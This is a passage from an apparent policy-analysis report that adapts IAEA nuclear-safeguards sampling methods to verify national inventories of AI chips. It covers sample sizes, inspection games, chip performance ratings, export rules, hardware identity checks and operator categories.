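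The rule assumes that every item in a stratum holds the same amount. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* that the IAEA's plans make this assumption and use an average for the amount. With chips, the average could mislead inspectors badly. If they put all one million chips in one stratum, the average rating is 1 and the formula again gives 300 checks. But a random draw from that stratum would include only about 60 of the newest chips, far fewer than the 150 needed. Jaech and Donoho (1989) consider how to adjust the sample when items differ in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*. A simple and cautious adjustment is to use the highest rating in the stratum instead of the average. For the unsorted inventory, *x* is then 2.5 and the formula gives about 750 checks, 450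 more than if the chips are sorted by class.

### Splitting the loss across classes

Spreading the theft of chips across several classes does not work against the IAEA's rule. A party might try it in the hope that three small losses would each go unnoticed where one large loss would not.

Suppose the party takes an amount $M_k$ from stratum *k*. The checks there miss it with probability $(1-n_k/N_k)^{M_k/x_k}$. Under the rule, $1-n_k/N_k$ equals $\beta^{x_k/M}$, so this probability is $\beta^{M_k/M}$. The party escapes only if the checks miss the loss in every stratum, so the probabilities multiply:

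$$\prod_k \beta^{M_k/M} = \beta^{\left(\sum_k M_k\right)/M} = \beta$$

The last step holds because the amounts add up to *M*.

For example, the party could take 1,000 of the newest chips, 5,000 H100s and 10,000 older chips, which together make 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would miss the loss 47% of the time for the newest chips, 22% for the H100s and 47% for the older chips. They would have only a 53% chance of noticing the loss among the newest chips, but a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the three losses.

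This works because each missing H100-equivalent adds the same risk of detection wherever it comes from. One of the newest chips provides ten times the computing power of an older chip and is ten times as likely to be in the sample. The IAEA manual gives three examples of diverting 1,500 kg from the seven strata of the fuel plant. The chance of escaping detection is between 4.3% and 4.9% in each, slightly below 5% because the sample sizes were rounded up.

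### The same 300 checks at equal rates

If inspectors sampled every class at the same rate, they would make 60 checks on the newest chips and 120 on each of the other classes. The table shows how often each plan would detect the loss of a full goal quantity from a single class.

| Performance class | Chips the party must take | Checks: IAEA rule | Detection probability | Checks: by chip count | Detection probability |
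|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 4,000 | 150 | 95% | 60 | 70% |
| H100 | 10,000 | 120 | 95% | 120 | 95% |
| Older | 40,000 | 30 | 96% | 120 | over 99.9% |

A party that knew about the equal rates would take the newest chips and escape detection 30% of the time. Most of the 120 checks on older chips would be wasted, since 30 would be enough for 96% detection. Reaching 95% for the newest class at equal rates would take 750 checks, the same as with the unsorted list. Neyman allocation does better than equal rates here. With the missing shares assumed earlier, it reaches about 90% for the newest class, but only because those shares happened to result in many checks there.

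Whether a 70% chance of detection is good enough depends on what a party stands to lose. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behavior. In the simplest model, a party cheats if its gain times the chance of escape exceeds its penalty times the chance of detection. The penalty needed to deter cheating therefore rises from just over 5% of the gain at 95% detection to about 43% at 70% detection. Penalties between states are often weak and slow, so the difference could matter a good deal.

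### The game between inspector and violator

The IAEA's rule keeps the chance of escape at 5% however the party splits the loss, but a different division of the 300 checks might lower it. Modeling the inspection as a game can show whether it would. The party chooses which items to falsify to maximize its chance of escape, and the inspectors choose the sample sizes that minimize that maximum, which is a minimax solution.

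The IAEA manual takes the solution from earlier work by the mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus. When every check costs the same, the inspectors should divide their checks in exact proportion to the amount of material in each stratum. The total number of checks *n* then satisfies

$$\beta = \left(1-\frac{M}{\sum_k N_k x_k}\right)^{n}$$

This formula gives 298.1 checks for the invented inventory, split into 149.0, 119.2 and 29.8 for the three classes. These round up to 150, 120 and 30 again.

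The manual leaves out the violator's best strategy because inspectors do not need it to draw their sample, but that strategy shows why inspectors cannot do better. Suppose the party removes 1% of every class, or 2,000 of the newest chips, 4,000 H100s and 4,000 older ones, which together provide 10,000 H100-equivalents. Each check then has a 1% chance of finding a missing chip, whichever class it falls in, so inspectors miss everything with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, however they divide the checks. If they use the 150–120–30 division, the party cannot raise its chance of escape above 4.9%. That chance is 4.8% if it takes only the newest chips and 4.2% if it takes only older ones.

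Game theory thus supports the IAEA's rule, and for this inventory the two give the same plan. Two practical consequences follow.

Inspectors should not make fewer checks in a stratum just because checks there are expensive. The manual extends the game to checks with different costs and shows that, once *M* and β are fixed, the sample sizes do not depend on cost. In estimation, by contrast, the best plan makes fewer checks in expensive strata. If a check on one of the newest chips costs four units and any other check costs one, the full plan costs 750 units. Inspectors with only 375 units should halve the checks in every class and accept a detection probability of about 78%. If they cut checks only on the newest chips, the party would take its chips from that class.

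The inspectorate can also publish its sampling rates. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes "leadership", in which an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Compute-weighted allocation suits this because a party that knows the rates cannot use them to find a weak class. Inspectors need to keep secret only which serial numbers they will draw, at least until the operator can no longer move chips to fill the gaps.

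### Losses hidden by measurement error

The checks described so far have a clear result, because the chip is either there or not. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, call this attributes sampling. They contrast it with variables sampling, in which inspectors compare their own measurements with the declared figures and have to allow for errors in both.

Nuclear inspectors often have to measure material, so a party can also cheat by taking a little from many items and hoping that each shortfall looks like measurement error. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. A party that wants 8 kg could take four whole assemblies or two pins from each of 192. If inspectors examine 100 assemblies,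 they have only about a 15% chance of picking at least one of the four. They are almost certain to pick at least one of the 192, but then they have to notice that two of its pins are missing.

In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues studied what happens when a party combines such tactics across strata. The IAEA usually calculates the detection probability for each stratum separately, assuming that the party takes a full goal quantity from it. Bevill and colleagues instead searched for the combination of partial losses that inspectors were least likely to detect.

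Their main example is a uranium enrichment plant with synthetic but realistic figures. It has 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched and 600 of natural. Inspectors use three instruments of differing precision and judge a cylinder faulty if its measurement is more than three standard deviations from the declared value. A weapon would take a different amount of each material, so each has its own goal quantity, and the fractions of these quantities that the party takes must add up to one. The researchers divided each stratum's possible losses into 100 steps and tested 810,000 combinations. A faster search method gave the same answer.

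The weakest single stratum was natural uranium, with a detection probability of 13.2%. The party's best combination lowered the detection probability to 11.2% by taking about 80% of a goal quantity from the enriched cylinders, 20% from the depleted ones and nothing from the natural uranium. Each of the two strata it used had a detection probability of at least 15.5% on its own, so an inspector who looked only at the separate results would have expected the diversion in the natural uranium.

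In a second example, with 135 plutonium items in four strata, inspectors had at least a 90.8% chance of detecting a full loss from any one stratum. Spreading the loss across strata lowered this to 84.6%. The true minimum could be lower, because the search can only overestimate it and the figure fell as the search steps became finer.

In the uranium example, the party gains by taking material from more than one stratum. One enriched cylinder holds 60 kg of uranium-235, or 80% of the 75 kg goal quantity. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 cylinders, so a party that empties one has an 8.8% chance of detection. To get the remaining 20% from the same stratum, it would have to tamper with a second cylinder. It does better to take the rest from the depleted uranium, where the study's figures imply that it should remove about 0.3% from each of roughly 240 cylinders. Even the most precise instrument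 has a standard deviation of 0.5% there, so inspectors would miss nearly all of these shortfalls, and the added risk of detection is only 2.6%.

A party that removes whole chips has neither opportunity. A single chip holds at most 2.5 of the 10,000 H100-equivalents the party needs, so the party is never left with an awkward remainder to take from another stratum. A chip is either present or missing, so measurement error can't hide a small loss. The logarithm of the chance of escape falls in a straight line as the amount taken rises, so the party gains nothing by dividing that amount among strata. In the uranium plant, the relationship has curves and jumps, and the party can combine the favorable parts from different strata.

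Imperfect identification does not by itself give a party a reason to spread the missing chips across classes. If the party replaces them with fakes and inspectors recognize only half of the fakes they sample in every class, the detection probability falls from 95% to about 78%, however the party splits the missing chips. Doubling the sample to 600 checks restores it to 95%. If only the fakes in the newest class are this hard to recognize, the party does best to take chips only from that class, and inspectors would then need 300 checks there instead of 150.

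Chip inspectors could recreate the uranium problem by measuring larger units. Suppose they checked whole racks of 72 of the newest chips by power draw and accepted any reading within 5% of the expected value. If each chip drew an equal share of the power, a party could remove three chips from every rack without being noticed, even if inspectors measured every rack in the country. In the invented inventory, the removed chips would total about 8,300, or more than two goal quantities. Checking individual serial numbers is slower but much safer.

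If inspectors have to rely on measurements, they can add up the differences across a stratum as well as testing each item. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, this added test is better at detecting many small falsifications. Relying on measurements also changes the best division of checks. *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres, 1983) solves the game with measurement errors and applies the solution to a German plant that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. When all measurements cost the same, the number of checks in a stratum should be proportional to the number of items times the standard deviation of the measurement error. This has the form of Neyman allocation, with measurement error in place of the variation between chips. The paper also finds that the party's best strategy is to falsify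 every record slightly when it wants a small amount, and to falsify fewer records by more when it wants a large amount.

Weighting checks by compute, following the IAEA's rule, is therefore the right division if inspectors can tell reliably whether a declared chip is present and genuine. It may not be right if they have to rely on rough measurements.

### Mismatches in an honest inventory

The IAEA manual counts a single defect in the sample as detection, because this keeps the sample as small as possible. For chips, this rule would also count honest mistakes as detections. A 90-day-old register would still list roughly 1,100 chips that operators have replaced, and a sample of 300 would include at least one of them in about 28% of inspections.

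If inspectors ignored a single mismatch and treated two or more as detection, they would need about 475 checks to keep the detection probability at 95%. Even without a violation, roughly one inspection in ten would still produce two or more mismatches. Updating the register more often would help more. If the register were only nine days old, the chance of an innocent mismatch in 300 checks would be about 3%.

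The manual leaves open how inspectors should respond to a defect. They might check the whole stratum, let the operator correct its records before another visit, or estimate how much material the defect could represent. For chips, a sensible next step would be to ask for the missing chip's repair or disposal record and draw a second sample, because the first sample of 300 is large enough to detect a serious violation but far too small to estimate its size.

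### Sorting by class, operator and region together

Inspectors may want to use all three stratification variables. Three performance classes, three operator types and four regions would give them 36 cells. The average cell would get only about eight checks, so 36 cells might seem to need many more checks in total than three classes.

Under a single national goal quantity, the 36 cells need hardly any more checks. Each cell gets three checks for every 10,000 H100-equivalents it holds, and the cells together hold the same million H100-equivalents as before. Rounding up adds less than one check per cell, so the total rises by at most 36. The result for split losses applies to cells as well as classes, so a party gains nothing by taking a few chips from each cell.

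Inspectors should still round each small cell's share up to one check. A cell with 1,000 older chips holds only 250 H100-equivalents, so its share is less than a tenth of a check. But if inspectors left out ten such cells, a party could take 2,500 H100-equivalents from them with no risk of detection and the other 7,500 from elsewhere, and its chance of escape would rise from 5% to about 11%. Inspectors could also merge small cells with similar ones.

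Inspectors could even do without cells. If they select each chip independently, with a probability of 0.0003 times its rating, they make 300 checks on average and detect the loss of a goal quantity with 95% probability. Aronow and Lopatto recommend this design for estimation. Under one national goal, therefore, sorting by operator or region does not improve detection of missing chips. Inspectors need another reason to use those variables, such as different access rules, different kinds of check, or a wish to draw a separate conclusion about each region.

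Drawing a separate conclusion for each region requires many more checks. Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 2,500 H100-equivalents in any one of the four regions. This goal quantity is a quarter of the previous one, so each region needs four times as many checks, and the total rises to about 1,200. The table compares several plans.

| Plan for the invented inventory | Approximate number of checks |
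|---|---|
| One national goal of 10,000, three classes | 300 |
| One national goal of 10,000, 36 cells | 300 to 336 |
| Goal of 2,500 in one region with a quarter of the computing power, national rates elsewhere | 525 |
| Goal of 2,500 in each of four regions | 1,200 |
| Goal of 278 (a thirty-sixth of 10,000) in each of 36 cells | 10,700 |

The extra 900 checks for four regional goals would be a poor use of money if inspectors cared only about the national total. With them, a party that took 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about a one in 160,000 chance of escaping detection, which is far lower than necessary. The extra checks make sense if a smaller loss in one region would be serious in itself. With only 300 checks, inspectors would detect the loss of 2,500 H100-equivalents from a single region about 53% of the time. The third plan in the table may be a reasonable compromise if one region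 is a particular concern.

An inspectorate should therefore decide how many goals it has before deciding how many cells to use. A negotiator who asks for "95% confidence in every region" may not realize that this quadruples the number of checks.

### Choosing the goal quantity

All these sample sizes depend on the goal quantity, which the IAEA manual treats as an input set by "external considerations". A critic could reasonably object that a precise formula is of little use if its most important number is arbitrary.

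Nuclear safeguards have a physical basis for the number, since a bomb needs a certain amount of material, but experts still disagree about it. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount a state might need to make one nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005, not the statistician who wrote *Sampling Techniques*) reports that an advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements. Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, and cites an estimate that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium.

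Reducing the goal quantity for chips eightfold, to 1,250 H100-equivalents, would raise the number of checks from 300 to about 2,400. The choice of *M* therefore affects the number of checks far more than the choice of strata does.

The goal quantity has almost no effect on how inspectors should divide the checks. With a goal of 1,250, half the checks would still go to the newest chips, 40% to the H100s and 10% to the older ones. Parties that disagree about the goal quantity could still agree on the strata and the proportions, and settle the total number of checks later.

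Inspectors can also publish the chance of detecting losses of different sizes, instead of treating the goal as a sharp line between safe and dangerous losses. With the 300-check plan, the chance of detecting a loss of *m* H100-equivalents is about $1-0.05^{m/10{,}000}$. This is 26% for a loss of 1,000, 78% for 5,000 and 99.7% for 20,000. Governments would learn more from these figures than from a statement that the inspectorate "meets its goal". A government that considers a loss of 5,000 dangerous could see how likely inspectors are to detect it and what a higher chance would cost.

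Inspectors can also start from the number of checks and calculate the goal quantity. If they have the budget for *n* checks, the smallest loss they can detect with 95% probability is about three times the total computing power divided by *n*. A hundred checks would give a goal quantity of 30,000 H100-equivalents, and a thousand would give 3,000. This does not show that either amount is safe to lose, but it keeps an inspectorate from adopting a goal that its budget cannot support. The IAEA has a similar problem. Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep its actual inspections less frequent than its goals imply.

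A party might try to stay below the goal by taking 2,500 H100-equivalents a year for four years. The plan works badly if the missing chips remain on the declared list, because each inspection can detect any chips taken so far. The losses at four annual inspections would be 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000, and the party would have less than a 0.1% chance of escaping all four. The plan becomes much more attractive if the party can write off the missing chips as broken after each inspection, which is another reason to certify disposals.

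The hardest part of the objection is what a goal quantity means for AI. Better algorithms, which have no equivalent for plutonium, can reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, so a figure that is adequate today may soon be too high. The time between inspections also matters. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and twice as many in 180 days, although the number of missing chips would be the same. An agreement would do better to set the goal quantity and the inspection interval together, and to specify when the parties must review both.

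## Performance class: sorting chips by computing power

Performance class is the only stratification variable that improves detection when inspectors have a single national goal quantity. If inspectors divide 300 checks 150–120–30 among the three classes of the hypothetical inventory, a party that takes the newest chips has a 5% chance of escaping detection, compared with 30% if they draw from the unsorted list.

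The gain depends on how unequal the chips are. Suppose inspectors base a stratum's sample size on its average rating, $\bar{x}$, and the party takes only the chips with the highest rating, $x_{\max}$. Its chance of escape rises from β to about

$$\beta^{\,\bar{x}/x_{\max}}$$

In the unsorted inventory, the average rating is 1 and the highest is 2.5, which gives 0.05 to the power 0.4, or 30%. A real inventory could be far more unequal, since Nvidia's newest chip does nearly 60 times as many operations per second as the weakest data center chip it recently sold. Inspectors can sort by computing power only if they agree on how to measure it, and the obvious measures rank some chips very differently.

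### Four ways to rate a chip

Inspectors could group chips by product generation, such as Nvidia's Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). They could also group them by peak operations per second, or by total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules that multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. Another option is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory.

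| Chip | First shipped | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 624 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 1,979 | 1 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 (Hopper) | 2024 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | about 17,500 | 8.8 | about 140,000 | about 22 |
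| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | about 1,500 | 0.76 | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8,000 | 1.6 or 4.0 |

The H100 and B200 figures come from *Chip Specifications* and *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, two lists by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The 910C figures are outside estimates, and Nvidia and Huawei announced the rest. The 950 comes in two versions with different memory.

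Product generation is the easiest of these to read off a label but the least useful. The H20 and the H100 belong to the same generation, but the H100 does almost seven times as many operations per second. Huawei's 950 is newer than its 910C but has a lower rating. A declared inventory would also have to define what one chip is before anyone could rate it. Epoch AI notes that when Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors, he was counting each half of a two-part chip, so the company had shipped three million chips.

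Peak operations per second is a better measure, but an agreement must specify the number format. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit numbers because the big laboratories now widely use them to train and run models. The choice usually makes no difference, since a chip does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. The B300, an upgrade of the B200, is an exception. It is no faster than the B200 with 8-bit numbers, but it does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with the B200's 9,000 trillion. The export rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP, so the B300 has a TPP of 54,000, 50% higher than the B200's. A party that wanted its B300s inspected lightly would therefore argue for the 8-bit measure.

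For most other chips, TPP and 8-bit operations give the same ratios. TPP is more practical because it already has a legal definition and exporters report it to the US government.

All these ratings describe a chip's theoretical performance. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) cites reports that the 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance when running trained models, less than its rating of 0.76. Rubin's peak 8-bit speed is three to four times that of the previous generation, but it was only 95% faster in a benchmark round described in HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Ratings that are too high do little harm in an inspection plan, because inspectors only make a few more checks than they need. A rating that is too low is more serious, because the inspected party can see which chips it could take with less risk of detection.

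### The H20

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market by cutting the H100's processing speed enough to comply with US export limits, but it kept the memory fast. An H20 performs 15% as many operations per second as an H100 and less than half as many as an A100. But IFP reports that it is 20% faster than an H100 at inference (running a trained model).

During inference, the processor often waits for data. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip reads the whole active part of the model from memory but does little arithmetic with it. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a chip serving few users at once performs one or two operations per byte it reads, although its design allows for two or three hundred. Memory bandwidth then determines the speed, and the H20's is about 20% higher than the H100's.

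Inference speed may matter even if the inspectors' agreement restricts only the training of new models. IFP argues that inference has become part of training, because developers use it to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving feedback. Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips equal 150,000 H100s in operations per second, but 1.2 million by IFP's estimate of their inference speed.

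Suppose 100,000 of the 400,000 older chips in the invented inventory are H20s. A party that wants the inference capacity of 10,000 H100s needs about 8,300 of them. The inspection plan meets its target for computing power, but its 30 checks spread over the whole older class give inspectors only a 47% chance of noticing that those H20s are missing.

A simple remedy is to give each chip two ratings, one for operations and one for memory bandwidth, and to set its sampling rate by the higher one. Each H20 then counts as 1.2 H100s. If the other older chips have 60% of an H100's bandwidth, as an A100 does, they count as 0.6 instead of 0.25. The H20s need 36 checks and the other older chips 54, while the two stronger classes keep their 120 and 150. The total rises from 300 to 360, and inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 H100s' worth of either operations or memory bandwidth.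 The 60 extra checks seem worthwhile because they remove the need to decide which rating is right.

Bandwidth is still a rough guide to inference, because the largest models run on many chips at once and the connections between chips also matter. Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, rates chips for inference by operations, memory and inter-chip communication. An inspectorate could use such an index as the second rating. It would be harder to negotiate than bandwidth, which is a single published figure, because every party could dispute the weight given to each component.

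### The January 2026 export rule

US export controls now depend on both processing power and memory bandwidth. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to sell a chip to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is below both limits, while the B200 is above both.

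A tariff that took effect the same day shows how precisely two numbers can identify a product. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second, as well as chips within a second pair of narrow ranges. The H200 falls within the first pair. The H100 has the same TPP but too little bandwidth, so the tariff doesn't cover it.

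Limits like these are a poor model for strata in one respect. They sort chips into those that qualify and those that don't, which puts the H20 and the H200 in the same group. Inspectors need to know how much computing power each chip has, because that determines how many of each to check.

The rule's testing requirement is more useful, and is the closest precedent for checking a chip's declared performance. Before export, an independent US laboratory must review every shipment and confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and connection speed. The lab may choose and test a representative sample of each batch. It must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can withdraw its qualification at any time for any reason. The exporter must also explain any change in the model's specifications since launch, which is sensible because chips with the same product name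 can perform differently.

Inspectors would have a harder job than the lab. The lab must check that chips are no more powerful than the exporter says, while inspectors looking for missing computing power must check that they are no less powerful. An exporter hands over its chips for testing in the United States before they enter service, but an operator would have to take chips out of use, in its own building, for inspectors it may not trust. The rule also sets no sample size, so a lab could follow it as written and still test too few chips to find a few mislabeled ones in a large batch.

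### Where to draw the boundaries

Survey statisticians often choose strata with a rule that Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published in 1959. The sampler divides the range of values into narrow bins of equal width, takes the square root of the number of items in each bin, and keeps a running total of the roots from the lowest bin to the highest. The sampler then sets the boundaries so that they divide the final total into equal parts. For two strata, the boundary goes where the running total reaches half its final value.

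For the invented inventory, the roots are 632 for the older chips, 632 for the H100s and 447 for the newest chips, and half their total is 856. The nearest possible boundary is just above the older chips, so the rule would put those in one class and the H100s and newest chips in the other.

This boundary is wrong for catching a deliberate violation. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection if inspectors treat every chip in a class as having that class's highest rating.

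| Classes | Checks |
|---|---|
| One class for all chips | 750 |
| Older chips; H100s and newest chips together | 480 |
| Older chips and H100s together; newest chips | 390 |
| Three separate classes | 300 |

Grouping the H100s with the newest chips rates 400,000 chips at 2.5 H100-equivalents each instead of 1. This overstates total computing power by 600,000 H100-equivalents, which requires 180 extra checks at three per 10,000. Grouping the older chips with the H100s overstates it by only 300,000 and requires 90 extra checks. Inspectors can calculate the overstatement for any grouping by multiplying the number of weaker chips by the gap in ratings. If a country has 1,000 chips of an unusual model rated 0.1 below the rest of their class, separating them saves only 0.03 checks, too little to justify the paperwork.

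According to Norris, the rule can fail even for estimating a total, the use Dalenius and Hodges intended, because it assumes that values are spread evenly within each stratum. When a claim is either entirely valid or entirely invalid, most errors are exactly zero and the rest are large, and missing chips have the same pattern. But in the invented inventory, if equal shares of every model are missing, the rule's boundary gives a standard error for the total only about 1% larger than the other boundary does.

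Chip inspectors can search for the best class boundaries directly, without a rule of thumb. In one population of 1.7 million medical claims, Norris found only 4,000 distinct amounts, and proved that the best boundary can fall in at most four places within a run of identical values, which makes a direct search practical. A chip inventory has even fewer distinct values, since chips of the same model share a rating. There are only 969 ways to divide 20 models, ranked by rating, into four classes, and a computer can try them all instantly. Inspectors could also make every common model its own class.

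### Unequal chips within a class

A class will probably contain chips with different ratings, because inspectors will group rare models together and makers sell variants of the same chip. Suppose half of the 200,000 newest chips are rated 2 and half are rated 3. The average is still 2.5, so the plan still allots 150 checks. A party that takes only the stronger chips needs 3,333 of them instead of 4,000, so its chance of detection falls from 95% to about 92%.

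Inspectors can restore the 95% by treating every chip in the class as a 3, which takes 180 checks. Or they can split the class, with 60 checks on the weaker chips and 90 on the stronger ones. The total is still 150, so the split requires no extra checks if the declaration lists the two models separately.

Nuclear inspectors have studied the same problem with containers that hold unequal amounts of material. Jaech and Donoho start with the simplest case, in which the weights cluster tightly around a few typical values. They then derive adjusted sample sizes for a more general spread of weights, assuming the violator follows a particular strategy. Chips resemble the simple case because their ratings cluster by model, and inspectors know the clusters from the declaration.

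Norman and colleagues treat the mass of each item as random. In their model, the operator empties as few items as possible to collect the amount it wants. The number of falsified items and the sample size inspectors need therefore vary by chance, so Norman and colleagues calculate the expected cost and the expected probability of selecting a falsified item. Chip inspectors can mostly skip this step because they can look up each model's rating. The remaining variation is minor. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell chips in Nvidia's integrated GB200 and GB300 systems have a speed rating 10% higher than the same chips sold separately. If a class were half of each, the chance of detection would fall by less than one percentage point.

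### How fast the classes go out of date

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s by October 2025, not counting the versions it made for China. The B200s and B300s, which belong to the Blackwell generation, made up 37% of these chips and, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, about 60% of their computing power. Blackwell accounted for about a third of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2025, and nearly 70% of its data-center computing revenue in the next quarter. An inspectorate that had defined its top class as "Hopper" in late 2024 would have needed a new top class within six months.

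The B300 then displaced the B200. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia has since begun shipping Rubin, but it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter, according to Epoch AI. Shipments of the version of Google's chips made with Broadcom reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 20% more powerful in three months.

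Older chips remain worth inspecting after newer ones overtake them. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, and that developers have kept using earlier generations to train leading models for about four years.

Adding each new generation to a class called "newest" would therefore cause problems. If the country in the example bought 20,000 Rubin chips and inspectors sampled them at the newest class's usual rate, a party would need only about 1,140 of them to reach the goal quantity, and inspectors would have a 57% chance of noticing. If the Rubin chips had their own class, inspectors would need to check 53 of them for a 95% chance.

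Adding that class would not affect the others, because each chip's sampling rate depends only on its own rating, at about 0.03% per H100-equivalent. An agreement could fix this rate, list a rating for each model, and require a rating for every new model before a party enters it in the register. The inspectorate could then recalculate the sample whenever a party updated its register, without anyone having to renegotiate class boundaries. This seems much safer than writing classes into a treaty.

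The total number of checks would still have to grow. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. If the invented inventory tripled and inspectors still made 300 checks, their chance of detecting a loss of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 95% to 63%.

The measure of computing power may also need updating. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li (2026) found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A goal quantity fixed in operations would therefore have represented, on average, almost 80% more of this inference capacity by the end of that year. The H100 is also losing its place as the reference chip, since Li's index measures chips in GB300 equivalents, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).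 Changing the reference chip alone would not affect the checks, provided the inspectorate also converted the goal quantity.

### Confirming a chip's model

A performance rating is useful only if inspectors can tell which model they are looking at, because a party could replace one of the newest chips with a much weaker one and copy the original's label onto it.

The cheapest safeguard is to ask the manufacturer which model it sold under each serial number. This exposes invented numbers and numbers that belong to a different model, but it cannot show that the number is on the right chip. It also will not always show who should have the chip, because other companies, such as Dell and Super Micro, assemble most of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips. The manufacturer's independence matters too. Nvidia has little reason to help a Chinese operator deceive inspectors, but Huawei's records on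 Huawei chips in China would come from a company under the inspected government's authority.

A cryptographic check ties a chip's identity to its hardware. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps or publishes a matching certificate. Inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and they verify the signature against the certificate. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-center chips since the H100, but the A100 and other older models lack an equivalent, so the check would work least well in the older classes. A valid signature proves that the genuine chip signed the number, but not that the chip is in the rack being inspected, because a replica could forward the number over a network to the real chip elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect the server from outside networks first. The check also relies on the manufacturer never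 having leaked its keys.

Inspectors can also time the chip on a calculation they bring with them. An H20 mislabeled as an H100 would take almost seven times as long to multiply large matrices. The same test could not distinguish an H100 from an H200, which has the same processor, so inspectors would need a second test that reads through the whole memory. The H200 has 141 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, and reads it about 40% faster. Both tests are short, and a non-working replica would fail them immediately.

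A slow result in a timing test may mean a weaker chip, or only poor cooling or a power limit, and an operator could blame cooling or power as an excuse. The result also depends on the software and the load. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software improvements alone raised some benchmark scores by up to 1.6 times between two rounds. Nexithon Technologies reports that Rubin systems produced about 48,900 units of text per second when serving 1,536 requests at once, but about 800 when serving five. Inspectors should therefore run their own fixed program and compare the result with results from chips of the same model that they have tested elsewhere. Even then, a fast result shows only that some sufficiently fast chip did the work, and that chip might be in another rack or have a different serial number.

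The cryptographic check and the timed test cover each other's weaknesses fairly well if inspectors run them together on a disconnected server. The signature identifies the chip, and the timing shows that it performs as its model should. A party could still defeat both by wiring the server to a hidden chip nearby, so inspectors would also have to look inside the server. They would need to do this for only about 300 chips, but each check would take much longer than reading a label. Some operators may allow more of this inspection than others.

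## Operator type: hyperscaler, other civilian and military

A cloud company with thousands of identical servers can take one out of service for an hour while inspectors test it. A university with a single AI machine would have to stop all work on it, and a military base might not let inspectors bring in a laptop. All three could own the same model of chip, but they belong in separate strata because inspectors may have to check them in different ways.

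The three usual categories are hyperscalers, other civilian operators and the military. "Other civilian" covers specialist cloud companies, AI developers that own chips, universities and most government laboratories. The military category should include intelligence agencies, whose data centers are at least as secret as military ones. Inspectors need a rule for deciding who operates a chip before they can use these categories.

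### Four meanings of "operator"

The operator could be the owner of the chips, the owner of the building, the cloud provider that rents out computing time, or the end user whose programs run on the chips. Google is all four when it trains a model on its own chips in its own building, but in other arrangements the roles can be split among different parties.

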